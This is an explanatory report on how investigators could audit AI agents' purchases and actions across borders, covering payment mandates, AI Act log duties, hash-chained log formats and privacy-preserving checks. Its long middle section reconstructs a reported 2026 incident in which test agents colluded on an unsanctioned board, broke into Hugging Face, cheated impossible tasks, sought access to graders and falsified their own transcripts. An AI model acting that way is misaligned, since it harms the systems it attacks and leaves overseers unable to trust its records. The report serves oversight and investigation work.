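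EU governments are due to offer citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which should make qualified signatures much easier to create. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance and a European wallet project called WE BUILD see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents' purchases. Qualified signatures would strengthen the open mandate but not the closed one, because the agent signs the closed mandate and only a human can make a qualified signature.

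Consent rules also differ between countries. For most online payments, EU law requires the customer to approve a specific amount and payee. An open mandate to spend up to $200 at any of three shops doesn't fit this rule well. Payment companies may be able to treat the later purchase as one the shop initiates under a standing permission, as with many subscriptions. But the customer can then have up to eight weeks to reclaim a payment higher than they could reasonably have expected, even if every signature is valid.

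The rules on losses may matter more to an ordinary shopper. Under the official commentary on US debit card rules, a customer who gives somebody a card is liable if that person spends more than the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop. The commentary refers to people such as relatives and co-workers, and it isn't clear whether an AI agent counts. Credit cards give the shopper different grounds for a dispute. In the EU, the bank has to refund an unauthorised payment promptly unless it suspects fraud by the customer, and its record that somebody used the card doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. A shopper with a mandate showing that an agent spent $260 against a $200 limit could therefore get a refund in Germany but be refused one in Texas.

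Most of these protections are for consumers. The German manufacturer would depend largely on its contracts with its bank and the supplier, and a supervisor couldn't assume that a mandate meant the same thing in each contract.

Each private network also keeps its own records. If an agent makes one purchase through Visa, another through Mastercard and a third through ChatGPT, no company has a record of all three, and the schemes don't share a customer code like the CAT's. An investigator could match AP2 purchases by the agent's public key, which is in every open mandate, unless the agent used a new key for each task.

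## Logs of what agents did: legal duties and proposed formats

A mandate for the component purchase might show that the German manufacturer's agent was allowed to spend $50,000. The US authority would need the agent's activity log to learn who proposed the new delivery address and how the agent responded, but it starts its inquiry seven months after the purchase. The EU's AI Act, the best-known law on AI logs, sets a minimum retention period of six months, and it probably doesn't apply to this agent.

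### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. The "provider" in the table is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which may not be the company that supplies the underlying model.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
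| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | The same, for the logs it controls |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and banks keep these logs with their other regulatory records. The Act gives the logs' purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but lists required contents only for remote biometric identification. Two companies' logs could therefore both comply but share almost no fields.

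These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect a week earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, so there is still no official EU standard for logs.

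Most systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a high-risk agent in November 2027 and avoid the logging duties for years. It isn't clear whether replacing the model behind the agent would count as a significant change.

#### Is a purchasing agent high-risk?

The list of sensitive uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Buying parts and paying invoices aren't on it. A shop's sales agent might be high-risk if it decided whether individual customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, but it wouldn't be if it ran the same check on a company. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The 2026 amendments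 include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but having a code doesn't make an agent high-risk.

The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain data, including those that supply both an agent and its underlying model. However, the AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so this power wouldn't help a sanctions investigation.

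An older law, Germany's Commercial Code, requires businesses to keep their commercial letters for six years, and the agents' offers and acceptances probably count as letters even though no person read them. The duty wouldn't cover the agents' internal steps, such as checking an address against their instructions.

### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit what their agents can do, give each agent an identity traceable to a responsible person or department, and monitor what the agents do. Compliance is voluntary, so the Singapore supplier does not have to follow it.

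Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents' risks, in a report from a conference that Singapore organised in May. They describe some of the principles as well established but say that practices for systems of several agents are still being researched. A purchase negotiated between two companies' agents involves such a system.

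In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents. One of its centres proposed a project on agents' identity and authorisation, and asked how companies could make agents' logs tamper-proof and link each action to a human's approval. The project would produce voluntary guidance.

### A proposed log entry, field by field

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for these logs. Sharif, who works for the security company CyberSecAI, submitted the first version to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in March and the second (numbered 01) in August. The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and not a standard. The IETF's page for the first version shows no sign that the organisation had adopted it.

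Every entry must have twelve fields. The values below are invented and simplified, and describe the moment when the purchasing agent pays.

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| record_id | R-3 | This entry's own reference |
| timestamp | 12 March 2026, 14:05:10.320 | When the event happened |
| agent_id | The manufacturer's purchasing agent | Which agent acted |
| agent_version | 2.1.0 | Version of the agent's software |
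| session_id | Run 40 | Groups the entries from one run |
| action_type | Tool call | One of seven types; others include decisions, delegations and errors |
| action_detail | Payment tool, hash of the instructions | What the agent did |
| outcome | Success | Or failure, timeout, denied, escalated |
| trust_level | L2 | How well the agent's identity was checked, from L0 (not at all) to L4 |
| record_phase | After the action | Whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
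| parent_record_id | R-2 | The entry before this one |
| prev_hash | b204 | Hash of the entry before this one |

The record_phase field is new in the August version. A log written after a payment can show that it went through, but not that anybody checked it first. Sharif therefore requires two entries for high-risk systems, one for the decision to allow a payment and one for the result.

There are also fifteen optional fields, including the model's name and the result of a sanctions check. Leaving the model's name optional seems a mistake, because supervisors would need it to link similar failures at different companies.

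The draft also forbids storing the agent's raw inputs and outputs in the log, which holds only their hashes. A company that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system. This protects privacy, but an investigator who obtained only the log couldn't read the delivery address. The sanctions field records "clear", "match" or "error", but not the name that was screened. In the component purchase, the entry would probably be "clear", because the agent had screened the supplier and not the real recipient.

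Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the AI Act, but the draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date. Its compliance checklist also treats the biometric requirements as if they applied to every high-risk system.

### A chain of three entries

The prev_hash field turns separate entries into a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. In the draft's notation:

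prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a rule for writing an entry's fields in a fixed order and layout, so that everyone hashes the same characters. SHA-256 is a common hash function, and "hex" means the result is written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Real hashes have 64 characters, but the ones below are invented and have four. The events are in plain words for readability.

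| Entry | Event | prev_hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Run starts | None | 7c1e |
| R-2 | Agent accepts delivery to Warehouse B | 7c1e | b204 |
| R-3 | Agent pays $48,000 | b204 | 19fd |

If somebody at the manufacturer later changes "Warehouse B" to "Warehouse A", the hash of R-2 changes to, say, e83a, but R-3 still contains b204. An investigator who recalculates the hashes will see from the mismatch that R-2 has changed since R-3 was created, but the hash won't show what R-2 originally contained.

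The chain stops a forger who can change one entry but not the later ones. The manufacturer controls the whole log, so it has other options:

| What the manufacturer does | Does the chain still check out? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Never logs the new address | Yes | The supplier's copy of the message |
| Logs the wrong address from the start | Yes | The supplier's copy, or the shipping papers |
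| Deletes R-3 | Yes | The bank's payment record |
| Changes R-2, then recalculates R-3 | Yes | An outside copy of R-3's original hash |

Signing each entry doesn't prevent any of this if the manufacturer holds the signing key.

Sharif's draft partly addresses the deletion of a log's last entries by having each run finish with a closing entry that includes the number of entries. But agents sometimes crash before writing one, and the draft allows monitoring software to add it afterwards. A company could therefore delete the last ten entries and claim that the agent crashed.

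The draft also recommends that better-verified agents leave the logging to a separate component, such as a gateway that all their traffic passes through. Sharif argues that this component has no incentive to alter the records. That may be true of the software, but in the draft's example the same company, Acme, runs both the agent and the gateway, so the arrangement guards against a misbehaving agent but does little about a dishonest company. An optional second copy of the log, kept by an outside auditor, would be more convincing.

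### Witnesses and receipts

An outside witness can make rewriting detectable without reading the log. At the end of the run, the manufacturer sends the hash of the last entry, 19fd, to a timestamp service, which signs the hash together with the time. If the manufacturer later rewrites R-2 and recalculates everything after it, the chain will end in a different hash from the one the service signed. The manufacturer could still rewrite the log before sending the hash, so a company that sends one hash a day has up to a day to alter entries undetected.

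*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, suggests registering important records with a "transparency log", a public or shared list that only allows additions and gives a signed receipt for each one. The log must show everyone the same history, and a cautious company can register with several logs in case one is compromised.

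A witness shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record may be false or incomplete. The other party's evidence is more useful for detecting this. Suppose the purchasing agent signs its acceptance of Warehouse B and the sales agent returns a signed receipt containing the acceptance's hash. Each company then holds the other's signature. If the manufacturer's log omits the acceptance, the supplier can produce it, and the manufacturer can't plausibly call it a forgery unless somebody has stolen the agent's key.

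Two companies that collude can sign a false record of a conversation, and a company that refuses to issue receipts leaves a gap in the record. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design solves neither problem.

### Matching two companies' logs

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that all the records of one task share a trace identifier, which the agents pass along with their messages. Each record also contains a parent identifier, which names the step that led to it. Both companies' records of the component purchase could contain the trace identifier T-55:

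| Record | Kept in | Parent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE-1 | Germany | None | Manager tells the agent to buy components |
| DE-2 | Germany | DE-1 | Purchasing agent asks for a quote |
| SG-1 | Singapore | DE-2 | Sales agent quotes $48,000 and proposes Warehouse B |
| DE-3 | Germany | SG-1 | Purchasing agent accepts |
| SG-2 | Singapore | DE-3 | Sales agent issues invoice 7731 |

An investigator with both logs can put the steps in order even if the clocks disagree. With only the German log, the investigator can still see that DE-3 answered a record called SG-1, and can ask Singapore for that record by name. Foreign authorities are more likely to help with a request that specific.

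Kuehlewind and Birkholz also want a separate record each time an agent's permissions change. An investigator could replay these records in sequence and work out what the purchasing agent was allowed to do on the day of the purchase, even if the company had changed the limits every week since.

The other company also receives this information. The supplier could use the trace and parent identifiers to learn roughly how many steps the manufacturer's purchase had involved and how they were connected. The agents also pass along a delegation chain, which lists everyone who acted earlier in the task by name or pseudonym. Before sending the list, a company can replace it with a meaningless code and keep the key. An investigator would then need the company's help to read the list, much as US regulators now need a broker's help to identify the customers behind the codes in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

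The draft's field names are still placeholders, and several of the specifications it needs don't exist yet. It was due to expire on 19 November 2026 unless renewed.

### A test with simulated organisations

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built and tested a system that checks agents' requests between organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so no central authority is needed. Software outside the AI model makes four kinds of check:

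- whether the agent's key signed the request
- whether a recognised organisation vouches for that key
- whether the agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions
- whether the rules allow the action

A signed hash chain records each permitted action with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs.

The researchers simulated eight universities, each with five agents for offices such as admissions and financial aid. They tried 14 attacks, most of them inside one university and the rest between two. Each attack had five wordings, and each wording ran three times on each of five AI models, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped the attack.

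| Attack | Stopped without the checks | Stopped with all four |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Agent's model secretly replaced | 0% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The overall figures include some results that Nguyen and Husain inferred without running the trials. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), so the system didn't get its results by blocking everything.

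The checks worked well against impostors and altered agents, but not against manipulation of a genuine agent. In the component purchase, they would probably have stopped an outsider from running an agent in the manufacturer's name, but they wouldn't have stopped the sales agent from persuading the purchasing agent to accept a new address.

Some of the results may not carry over to real companies. The five models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old, and four of them also served as judges. Results moved by 10 to 25 percentage points even for attacks that no check addressed, so small differences mean little. The system also relies on the agent's host computer to report accurately which model is running.

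The test of the log was much smaller. The software detected every kind of change the researchers tried, including altered times and forged signatures. It missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. All eight organisations wrote to one shared log, so the experiment didn't test whether an investigator could match logs kept by separate companies, which is the harder problem for supervisors.

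### Storage, secrets and deletion

Computing power and storage aren't much of an obstacle. Nguyen and Husain's checks took about 0.174 milliseconds per request, while a call to an AI model usually takes seconds. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 log entries a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year, before compression. Getting a timestamp from an outside service takes longer, at 50 to 200 milliseconds, but one timestamp can cover many entries.

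Those estimates are for entries that contain hashes, and storing the full text takes more room. An agent typically resends the whole conversation to its model at every step. If each of 200 steps adds 500 words, the conversation reaches 100,000 words, but a log that stores every input in full reaches about 10 million. That is only about 60 megabytes, and a company can avoid most of it by storing each message once. Securing and searching the text would probably cost more than storing it.

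The text is also sensitive. The manufacturer's log might contain employees' names, remarks about them, and the highest price the manufacturer was willing to pay, which the supplier could use in negotiating the next order. Someone who has the hash of a short text may be able to work out the text by guessing, and Sharif's draft, unlike Google's AP2 protocol, doesn't require added random data to prevent this.

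EU data protection law requires a company to delete personal data once it no longer has a good reason to keep it, and people can ask for deletion sooner. A legal duty to keep a record normally overrides such a request. Deletion and record-keeping therefore conflict least for high-risk systems, which will have a logging duty. The manufacturer has no such duty for most of its agent's log, so it would have to argue that a possible dispute or investigation justified keeping employees' data for years. A clear retention rule for purchasing agents would make keeping the data easier to justify, but it would also require storing more data about people who had done nothing wrong.

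Deleting an entry would normally break a hash chain. Sharif solves this by replacing the entry's content with a "tombstone" that keeps the entry's reference, time and original hash, so checking software accepts the gap. A dishonest company could remove R-2 the same way and cite privacy as the reason. An investigator who found a tombstone at the moment the address changed should ask to see the deletion request.

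### Does written reasoning show why an agent acted?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. The purchasing agent might have written, "The supplier says Warehouse A is full, so I will accept Warehouse B." If true, that would be very useful, because it would suggest that the agent was persuaded during the negotiation and that nobody at the manufacturer had ordered the change.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. These percentages may not apply to current agents, because the models are now old and answering test questions is different from making purchases. Still, an investigator can't assume that a factor played no part just because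 the reasoning doesn't mention it.

The manufacturer may not have the model's full reasoning, since some model providers give customers only a summary. In Sharif's format, the log contains at most a hash of the reasoning. If the text became available later, the hash could show that nobody had edited it, but not that it was an honest account.

Investigators could treat the agent's reasoning as a lead and test it by running the agent 100 times with the message about the full warehouse and 100 times without it. If the agent accepted Warehouse B in 80 of the first 100 runs and 3 of the second, that would be good evidence that the message affected its decision, whatever the agent had written. They could run this test only if the manufacturer had kept the agent's inputs and the provider still offered the same model.

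## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a US company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. Although this wasn't a commercial transaction and one company ran all the agents, investigators had to work out which of more than a thousand agents did what, in what order and why, and the agents had falsified some of the records.

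The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a specified weakness, and each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The attack escalated on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

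### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew AI agents were responsible but not whose they were, and it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

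OpenAI describes what happened next in a technical report. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to investigate an ExploitGym run. Among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, the staff found login credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI sent these to Hugging Face on 20 July, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The two companies could therefore match their records using the stolen credentials, which nobody had designed for that purpose.

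Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruders did to its systems, but not why. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence all along, in records detailed enough to reconstruct most of the attack, but they didn't help until someone read them. On 27 June, its staff investigated an alert and traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an earlier message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the board's significance at the time.

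### What METR received, and on what terms

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, and nearly all the records came from 7 to 13 July. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

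Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They couldn't take data from OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for it. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of its scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

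The main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's run, including its reasoning, its actions and the results. METR tested how complete the set was by picking messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one.

| Visit | Records available | Messages traced to the action that wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 280; 150,000 board entries, then 1.2 million | Not yet tested |
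| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts; 1.2 million entries | 3 of 15 about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts; 1.2 million entries | 93 of 100 on any subject |

OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it searched for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board. The simpler search produced a much better record, probably because nobody had to guess which actions would matter.

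Of the seven messages that METR couldn't trace to an exact action, it linked six to a likely agent and couldn't link the other to any agent. It concluded that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is plausible, but with one failure in a sample of 100, the true share of messages with missing authors could still be about 5%.

The report came out on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. Most of those four weeks went to obtaining fuller records and to rounds of drafting, feedback and redaction.

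### Times and names

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking the computer's clock. Suppose an agent saw 14:00, took nine more steps and then saw 14:10. METR would date the fifth step to 14:05, even if the first step had taken eight minutes.

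To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test is also weighted towards stretches where known times are close together. This accuracy is enough to show that the agents turned to Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, but not to show which of two messages came first when agents were replying to each other within seconds.

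Agents chose their own names on the board, and anyone could post under any name. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent, but found that this was usually true once it could trace messages to transcripts. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR found 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. No record outside the board confirmed who held each key, so METR relied on the transcripts, which existed only because OpenAI had kept them.

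A leading coordinator appears in the report as "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI removed the second half of its name to protect intellectual property. Readers can still follow that agent through the report, but they couldn't match it to a record elsewhere that used the full name.

### How METR inferred motive

About 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. METR had an AI model read their transcripts and tag every reason each agent gave. 97 agents mentioned learning about the program that would grade the test or gaining access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' past attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

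When limited to one main motive per case, the model tagged about 60% of cases as the grading program and about 30% as solutions or past attempts. METR therefore thinks the agents mostly wanted to understand the grading rather than steal answers. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both accounts rest largely on the same transcripts. The tag counts support METR's reading, but METR didn't have time to check the tags carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

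The agents' written reasoning was essential to reconstructing the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. They believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject those answers. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. An investigator who knew only the real rules of the test would have struggled to explain why the agents went to so much trouble.

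METR couldn't test the written reasoning by rerunning the agents under changed conditions, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down and made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

#### AI models as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, for most of the reading. At list prices this would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. Analysing two transcripts from a purchase like the $48,000 component order would therefore be cheap, especially since they would probably be much shorter.

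Reliability was a bigger problem than cost. The model missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to be biased toward the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The report doesn't mention having another developer's model read the same transcripts, which would have been a sensible check.

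### Falsified and missing records

Some agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. All were small, obvious tests, such as a command that printed "SPOOFTEST" instead of "REAL". But a skilful forgery would be harder to spot, and METR's search missed at least one case it already knew about.

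OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This seems inconsistent with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

Other gaps were more ordinary:

- Technical resets erased perhaps 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.
- Some agents also communicated through other websites, which the copy of the board didn't cover.
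- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered old messages but can't rule it out. If an outsider had held hashes of the messages, METR could have checked.
- A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why.

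Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that something may have happened even if the reviewed logs show no sign of it. This matters especially when the subjects of an investigation have edited the logs.

### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that public reports leave out much of what explains an agent's behaviour. They want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the AI system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They sort the causes of incidents into three types: the system itself, including how its developer trained it; the context, such as a malicious message; and the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request.

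By this standard, METR did very well on activity logs and learned a good deal about tools. It did poorly on the system, because it couldn't run the main model and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained that model. So METR could say a lot about context and reasoning, but the evidence on training comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI reports that probing for forbidden access became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. That would be an important cause, but no outsider has published a check of it.

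According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents like this one systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

### If the agents had belonged to several firms

METR's second visit suggests what might have happened if the agents had belonged to five companies and only one had cooperated. At the time, the investigators had about a fifth of the transcripts they would eventually see, and they could trace about a fifth of the sampled messages about the attack to an author (OpenAI later traced a few more). They were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they hadn't yet discovered the false entries. The comparison is loose because OpenAI had picked those transcripts for their relevance to the attack, and one company's share might be less informative.

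The message board would have helped because it held everyone's messages in one place, but METR had it because it was on OpenAI's own system. If the agents had met on a server in a third country, the investigators would have needed help from its host before they knew which companies to approach. Since the messages would have identified the agents only by names they chose themselves, each company would have had to search its own transcripts for the messages and report what it found.

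Every company would also have had its own lawyers, log format and trade secrets. OpenAI removed details about its agents' budgets and how often its systems reset. Five companies redacting their records separately could easily remove the values that connect them. They would also have a reason to remove these values if each hoped to show that another company's agent had started the attack.

Voluntary cooperation with one company took four weeks. If a company in another country refused to cooperate, an authority would probably need a treaty request between prosecutors, because agreements between securities regulators wouldn't normally cover a break-in at a technology company. The company might delete its transcripts or retire the model before an answer came.

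### California's lawsuit

METR admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. A court case doesn't need the company's invitation, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

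This is an allegation, and METR's findings can't settle it because its work didn't cover safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, a much narrower statement than California's.

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge can enforce both. California could therefore seek internal messages about the decision of 27 June, the training details that METR couldn't publish, and records from before 7 July, a period from which METR saw only one transcript. Messages from the earlier board may still exist. OpenAI told METR that moving to a new installation in early July had erased them, but it wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old installation's storage. OpenAI also kept the research model in restricted storage, so an expert might be able to test it if the court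 agreed.

The public may see little of this. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the state obtains much. The case will show only how far a US state can compel a US company to hand over records. If some of the agents had belonged to a company in Germany or Singapore that wasn't part of the lawsuit, California would probably have had to request that company's records through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which many countries restrict pretrial requests for documents.

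## Trials of checking transactions without pooling the data

When a German company can't or won't send its agent's log abroad, a foreign authority could send the company a query to run on the log. The company would run it on its own computers and return only the answer, perhaps with a mathematical proof that the answer was correct. Banks have tested this idea with payments, mostly using invented data. The most detailed tests come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Nobody seems to have tested it with AI agents' logs, though GLEIF says agents' payments will need compliance checks that protect privacy.

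### Four techniques

Suppose a German bank wants to know whether its customer is on a Singapore bank's private blacklist, but neither bank will show the other its data. Each bank can scramble the data with its own secret number, using a method that gives the same result whichever bank goes first. The secrets are needed because names are too easy to guess for the banks to swap plain hashes safely. Say the method is multiplication, the customer's name becomes the number 5, and the secrets are 3 for the German bank and 7 for the Singapore bank. The German bank sends 15, which the Singapore bank turns into 105. The Singapore bank sends its two blacklist entries, 5 and 8, as 35 and 56, which the German bank turns into 105 and 168. Since 105 appears in both results, the customer is on the list. Real systems use operations that are practically impossible to reverse, because anybody can undo a small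 multiplication.

Simple versions of this technique find only exact matches. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" would produce unrelated numbers, whereas ordinary sanctions software looks for similar spellings. Companies with an LEI are easier to match.

Federated learning lets banks train a shared detection model without pooling their data. Suppose the model gives some weight to how quickly money leaves an account after it arrives. Three banks each train it on their own customers' records and get weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They send these weights to a central server, which averages them to 0.7 and returns the result for another round of training. The records never leave the banks, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of them from the weights.

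A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers would convince the friend without revealing which ball is which colour. A bank can similarly prove that it checked a customer against a sanctions list and found no match, without naming the customer. But the bank could run the check on an invented customer, so the proof must also be linked to the real payment.

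The German manufacturer could also disclose one field of a signed record. Its software would add a random number to each field of a log entry, hash each field with its number, and sign the list of hashes. Months later, the manufacturer could give the US authority only the delivery address and its random number. The authority would hash the two together and find the result in the signed list, which would show that the address was in the entry when the manufacturer signed it. The price and the employees' names would stay hidden. AP2 already protects a shopper's list of permitted shops in much the same way.

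### Project Aurora

In BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023), researchers generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and companies, which used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They added money laundering schemes to the data. Some moved money through layers of accounts in several countries, and others split cash into deposits below the reporting threshold. The researchers then compared ways of finding the launderers:

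| Arrangement | What leaves the bank | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone, with fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Banks train a shared model on their own data | Model updates | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| Each country pools protected data | Protected records, within the country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| National pools train a shared model | Protected records within the country, model updates abroad | 70% | Over 75% |
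| All countries pool protected data | Protected records, including abroad | About 75% | 80% |

The best result came from pooling the data in protected form. The researchers had hoped to encrypt everything and analyse it without decrypting it, but the encrypted data were too large for their computers, so they encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the rest. When the records stayed at each bank, the shared model still found many launderers but could miss links between accounts at different banks, which an investigator would particularly want to see.

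Comparing the jointly trained model with fixed rules overstates the value of cooperation, because much of the improvement came from better software. Machine learning inside a single bank already found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. It also cut false alarms by about 40%, the same reduction as when all the banks trained a model together without sharing records.

The artificial data were also unusually tidy. Every bank used the same format, no fields were missing, and no scheme lasted more than 14 days. BIS called for pilots with real data and has since announced a second phase of Aurora.

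A related trial, Project Hertha, examined how a retail payment system could spot crime from minimal data. In 2025, BIS reported that this approach helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts than they would have found on their own, again in artificial data. This result is probably a better guide to the value of a shared view, because it compares the approach with banks' own detection models instead of old rules.

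### Project Mandala

Aurora looked for crime in past payments, whereas Project Mandala checked payments before the money moved. The BIS ran Mandala with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore.

One test involved a loan from Singapore to a Malaysian company. Malaysian companies need their central bank's approval before their foreign-currency debt to unrelated foreign lenders exceeds 100 million ringgit (roughly $25 million). At present, the borrower's bank typically asks the company to declare its debts and, if necessary, show an approval letter. BIS's *Project Mandala* (2024) describes how software could check the limit without either side revealing its figures. Suppose the company owes 70 million ringgit and wants to borrow another 20 million:

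1. The central bank picks a secret number, say 412, and adds it to both the existing debt and the limit, which gives 482 and 512.
2. The borrower's bank receives only the 482. It adds the new loan and gets 502.
3. The two computers compare 502 with 512 in encrypted form, and learn only that the loan is within the limit.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the existing debt. If the bank could repeat the check with invented loan amounts, it could work out the debt to the nearest ringgit from at most 27 answers. Someone would have to limit the number of questions and log them, as the US Treasury logs its searches of Swift data.

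For sanctions checks, Mandala used zero-knowledge proofs with public lists and encrypted matching with banks' private lists. Each proof included a hash of the public list, so the other bank could tell which version the sender had used. The first matching method could expose data if a bank broke the rules, so the team added a second method that stops when it detects cheating.

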